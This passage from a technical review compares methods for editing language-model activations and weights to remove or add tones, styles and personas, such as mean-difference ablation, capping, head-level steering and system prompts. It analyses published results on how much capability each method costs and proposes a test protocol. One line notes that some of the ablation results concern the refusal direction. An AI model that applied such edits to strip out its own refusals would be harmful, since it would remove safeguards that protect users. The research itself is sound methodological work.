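Tests that require the model to write out its reasoning are more informative. Dang and Ngo gave three of their models 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 90% with and without the edits, Llama 3.1 8B went from 82% to between 79% and 81%, and Gemma 2 9B went from 84% to 83%. With 100 problems, the standard error is about 4 points, so these results rule out a large loss but not a small one.

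In Gemma 2 9B, ordinary ablation made half of the replies collapse on prompts that called for the targeted behaviour, but it barely affected the model's mathematics. The choice of prompts therefore matters a lot, because a model can do well on a capability test even when the edit fails on the requests it was meant for.

### Is a rewritten answer a worse one?

Dang and Ngo counted rewritten answers using a similarity test that compares characters, so it doesn't measure whether the content is still right. "The answer is 42" and "The answer is 47" have a similarity of 0.94, although at least one must be wrong. Two correct recipes with different wording could easily count as a rewrite.

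To check for lost quality, they showed Qwen3 8B pairs of edited and unedited answers and asked which was more helpful, accurate and complete. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Net preference in this table is the percentage of wins for the edited answer minus the percentage of losses. All figures are for ordinary ablation:

| Model | Change in MMLU | Answers rewritten | Net preference |
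|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.7 | 87.5% | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.2 | 67.5% | −5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −0.7 | 59.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 45.8% | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.7 | 44.2% | −6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.1 | 35.2% | +2.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.1 | 30.2% | +9.5 |

The model that rewrote the most had no net loss of quality, and the model with the largest loss rewrote fewer than half of its answers.

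Dang and Ngo treat net preferences within 10 points as small, but that seems too lenient for Llama 3.1 8B. Because 81% to 83% of its comparisons were ties, a net preference of −10 means that the edited answer won about 4% of comparisons and lost about 14%, or more than three losses for each win. The ties also aren't good evidence of equal quality, because a judge that preferred whichever answer came first would reverse its verdict when the order was swapped, and the comparison would count as a tie.

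Those results are for refusal. The emotion directions from the same study are closer to tone, and ablating them also changed everyday answers. On Gemma 2 9B, ordinary ablation of the four emotions changed 54% to 66% of the answers to 50 everyday instructions, and centred ablation changed 32% to 36%. At this strength, the edits barely reduced the emotion in stories.

Some of the emotion edits weren't selective for their own emotion. In Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary ablation of happiness changed the model's top choice for the next token 31% of the time in happy stories and 37% in sad, angry and frightened ones. Centring reduced these rates to 15% and 13%. This comparison is quick to run, and an edit that fails it probably isn't worth testing further.

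### Quality after a weight edit

Xu and Sheng measured the quality of complete replies after their weight edit, which amplified a style instead of removing one. They averaged the results over eight styles, including rap, Chinese and French. GPT-4 graded Llama 3 8B's replies to 320 harmless prompts from 1 to 10, with its own answer as the reference for a 10. It also decided whether each reply had the requested style:

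| Method | Quality | Replies with the style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit, strength of 1 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Weight edit, tuned strength | 7.13 | 95% |
| Tuned weight edit, then fine-tuning | 7.95 | 96% |

The tuned edit lowered quality by 0.76 points. Some of that loss comes from the styles themselves, such as rap and 50-word answers. Using a system prompt to produce the same styles lowered quality by 0.27 points, so the edit itself seems to account for the other 0.49 or so. Fine-tuning after the edit more than recovered the loss, but it required 10,000 training examples for each style, which removes the method's main advantage of not needing training.

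The edit's average adherence over eight styles was four points lower than a system prompt's, although Xu and Sheng write that the edit achieves much higher adherence. The edit did better on mixtures of styles. Two edited mixtures, pessimistic with poetic and emoji with poetic, appeared in 95% and 92% of replies, compared with 75% for a mixed style requested in a prompt.

Losses on standard benchmarks were again smaller. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points in Llama 3 8B and by 0.7 to 1.2 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores fell further, by 3.4 points in both models, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes the models more willing to state unverified claims with confidence. All 14 scores fell, so the losses probably aren't just noise.

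### Why did the weaker edit score worse?

The weight edit with a strength of 1 had the lowest quality of any method. This is odd because a weaker edit should produce less of the style but stay closer to the original quality, and the tuned edits were only slightly stronger. The edit multiplies what each layer writes along the direction by 1 + α, which is 2 at a strength of 1 and 2.1 to 2.4 at the tuned strengths. A single bad style doesn't seem to explain the low quality, because the poetic style alone had the same pattern, with a quality of 5.15 at a strength of 1 and 7.17 when tuned.

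One possible explanation is the grading prompt, which told GPT-4 to include style adherence in its quality score. A good answer in the wrong style would then lose points. The averages allow a rough check. Suppose replies with the style have an average quality of a, replies without it have an average of b, and both values are the same at the two strengths. Then

0.95a + 0.05b = 7.13

0.45a + 0.55b = 5.23

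which gives a ≈ 7.3 and b ≈ 3.5. The penalty for missing the style would have to be almost four points. That is hard to reconcile with the unedited model, which never had the style and still scored 7.89. The explanation works only if GPT-4 graded the unedited replies without asking for a style, which the paper doesn't specify.

Otherwise, the weaker edit must have damaged the text in another way, perhaps by making replies switch between two styles or languages. Separate scores for content and style would have settled the question.

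Even the tuned result is only a rough guide to the effects of ablation, because amplification can push a component far above its normal range, whereas ablation sets it to zero.

### Capping only unusual components

One way to limit damage is to leave a component alone while it is within its normal range. To reduce cheerfulness, one could choose a ceiling c and remove only the excess:

h' = h − max(0, h·r − c)r

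With a ceiling of 4, the edits compare as follows:

| Component before | After zeroing | After capping | Distance moved by zeroing | Distance moved by capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Capping leaves ordinary activations mostly unchanged, which avoids the main problem with setting the component to zero. It also never raises a component that is already low. However, it only moderates a tone, so a reply can still be as cheerful as the cap allows.

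Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested capping in *The Assistant Axis*, a study of chat models that drift out of their usual assistant character. Their direction v was the average activation of the model as its default assistant minus its average when playing other roles. They wanted to keep the assistant component from getting too low, so they used a floor τ instead of a ceiling:

h' = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

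The persona study set the floor at the 25th percentile of the recorded components and applied it at several neighbouring layers. With suitable settings, the models kept roughly their original scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. But the study was about keeping a persona, so it doesn't show how well a ceiling would reduce a tone.

Capping at many layers can also change more tokens than capping at one. If the ceiling is the 95th percentile for plain text, the edit changes 5% of plain-text activations at each layer. If the layers were independent, 76% of plain-text tokens would be edited at least once over 28 layers. Activations are strongly correlated across layers, so the actual share would be lower, but it is worth measuring.

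Like gradient-based projection, capping can't be built into the weights, but it takes much less compute than K-Steering's classifier because it needs only one dot product and, when the component is out of range, one subtraction. The same idea could make gradient-based projection gentler, by editing an activation only when its classifier score is higher than normal for plain text. This would leave most plain text unedited, but the sign problem described earlier would remain unless the method also checked that each edit lowered the score.

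### Editing only the heads that carry style

Another option is to edit fewer parts of the model. Attention at each layer has several heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds their outputs. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream damages text because the stream mixes style with everything else the model has computed, so they looked for the heads where a persona first appears.

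Each persona's direction was computed as the mean difference in activations between replies with and without the persona, at the input and output of every attention and MLP step. In the residual stream, this direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B) and then stayed nearly constant. Steering that layer's output strongly increased the persona, while steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

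Next, they scored each head within the layer. If dᵢ is the mean difference in what head i adds to the stream, and D is the sum of these differences over all heads, the score is

sᵢ = dᵢ·D

The scores add up to |D|², so each score is one head's share of the layer's total difference. For example, if three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), then D = (4, 0) and the scores are 12, 4 and 0, so the first head accounts for three quarters of the difference.

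In both models, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues report that steering only those heads induced the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. They compared the methods by plotting persona strength against coherence, which is fairer than comparing them at the same nominal steering strength.

The experiment used additive steering, so we can only infer that the benefit carries over to ablation. Ablating a tone in three heads would mean applying I − rrᵀ only to those heads' parts of the attention output matrix. The other heads and the MLPs would still write along r. This should protect more of the model's abilities, but it could also leave more of the tone, especially if the model stores the tone in several places. Because the same heads served all six personas, removing only their component along r would be more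 selective than switching them off, which would probably affect many styles at once.

### What a prompt can do without an edit

A system prompt is the simplest alternative to either method, and in Xu and Sheng's test it preserved quality better than the weight edit. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting also outperformed the steering methods it tested on two Gemma 2 models. *AxBench* measured how well each method introduced a concept into a reply, so its results don't directly cover removing a tone.

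*AxBench* scored each reply from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. A fluent reply that expresses the concept but doesn't answer the question, with scores of 2, 0 and 2, therefore gets 0 overall instead of the 1.33 that an ordinary average would give.

Prompts take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Xu and Sheng simulated long conversations with a window of 8,192 tokens, deleting the oldest text when it filled up. At turn 36 this deleted the system prompt, and the style disappeared. Repeating the prompt at each turn preserved the style but filled the window by turn 23. The edited model kept the style in more than 98% of replies. The sudden failure at turn 36 is partly a result of the deletion rule, because software could keep the system prompt and delete old conversation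 instead.

### Conditions that favour each method

"Measured" in this table means an experiment tested the claim, though often with a different trait or type of edit. "Inferred" means the claim follows from the formulas or from indirect evidence.

| Condition | Method it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The direction has little overlap with ordinary activations | Ordinary mean-difference ablation | Measured after the last layer, where centring made little difference |
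| The direction has a large overlap | Centred mean-difference ablation | Measured after the last layer, where centring kept more ordinary answers intact |
| The edit must work in standard software at no extra cost | Mean-difference ablation in the weights | Inferred from the formula |
| The tone takes several distinct forms, each with its own direction | Gradient-based projection | Inferred from constructed examples |
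| Classifier gradients have little overlap with ordinary activations | Gradient-based projection | Inferred from the geometry |
| Only unusually strong tone is unwanted | Capping | Measured for the assistant persona, inferred for tone |
| A few attention heads produce most of the tone | Head-level editing | Measured for additive steering, inferred for ablation |
| The user controls the prompt and has room for it | A system prompt | Measured for inducing styles, inferred for removing them |

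No row gives measured evidence that gradient-based projection preserves capability better than mean-difference ablation, or the reverse.

### A test protocol

A fair test should compare the four combinations of direction and operation described earlier, with each edit removing the same amount of tone. Otherwise the weakest edit will seem safest because it does the least. Researchers can tune each edit on one set of questions until a judge's rating of the tone falls by, say, half. They should then use new questions to measure how much capability each edit removed.

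1. For trait strength, ask several hundred practical questions in the target tone and confirm that the unedited replies have it. Judges should see one reply at a time, without knowing whether it is edited, and rate only the tone. Human readers should check a sample of the ratings.

2. For fluency, report the share of replies that collapse and a separate rating of coherence. The compression test from *Centered Ablation* catches loops but not fluent nonsense, so it can't replace the rating.

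3. For free-form fidelity, ask neutral questions that don't call for the tone. List the facts and steps in each unedited answer, then count how many the edited answer keeps, contradicts or leaves out. This allows harmless rewording and catches a changed number that text similarity would miss.

4. For reasoning, use problems that require a written solution. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, enough to reduce the standard error to about 1 point for a model that solves 84% of them. Report how many solutions went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

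5. For the random-direction controls, match the size of the real edit at each activation. Use at least five random directions and run all the measures above on them.

6. For the prompting baseline, leave the model unedited and ask for a plain tone in the system prompt. Use the same questions, including those that ask for the target tone, since an edit may hold up better than a prompt when the user requests the opposite. If the prompt removes as much tone and keeps more of the content, an edit makes sense only where a prompt is impractical, such as in very long conversations.
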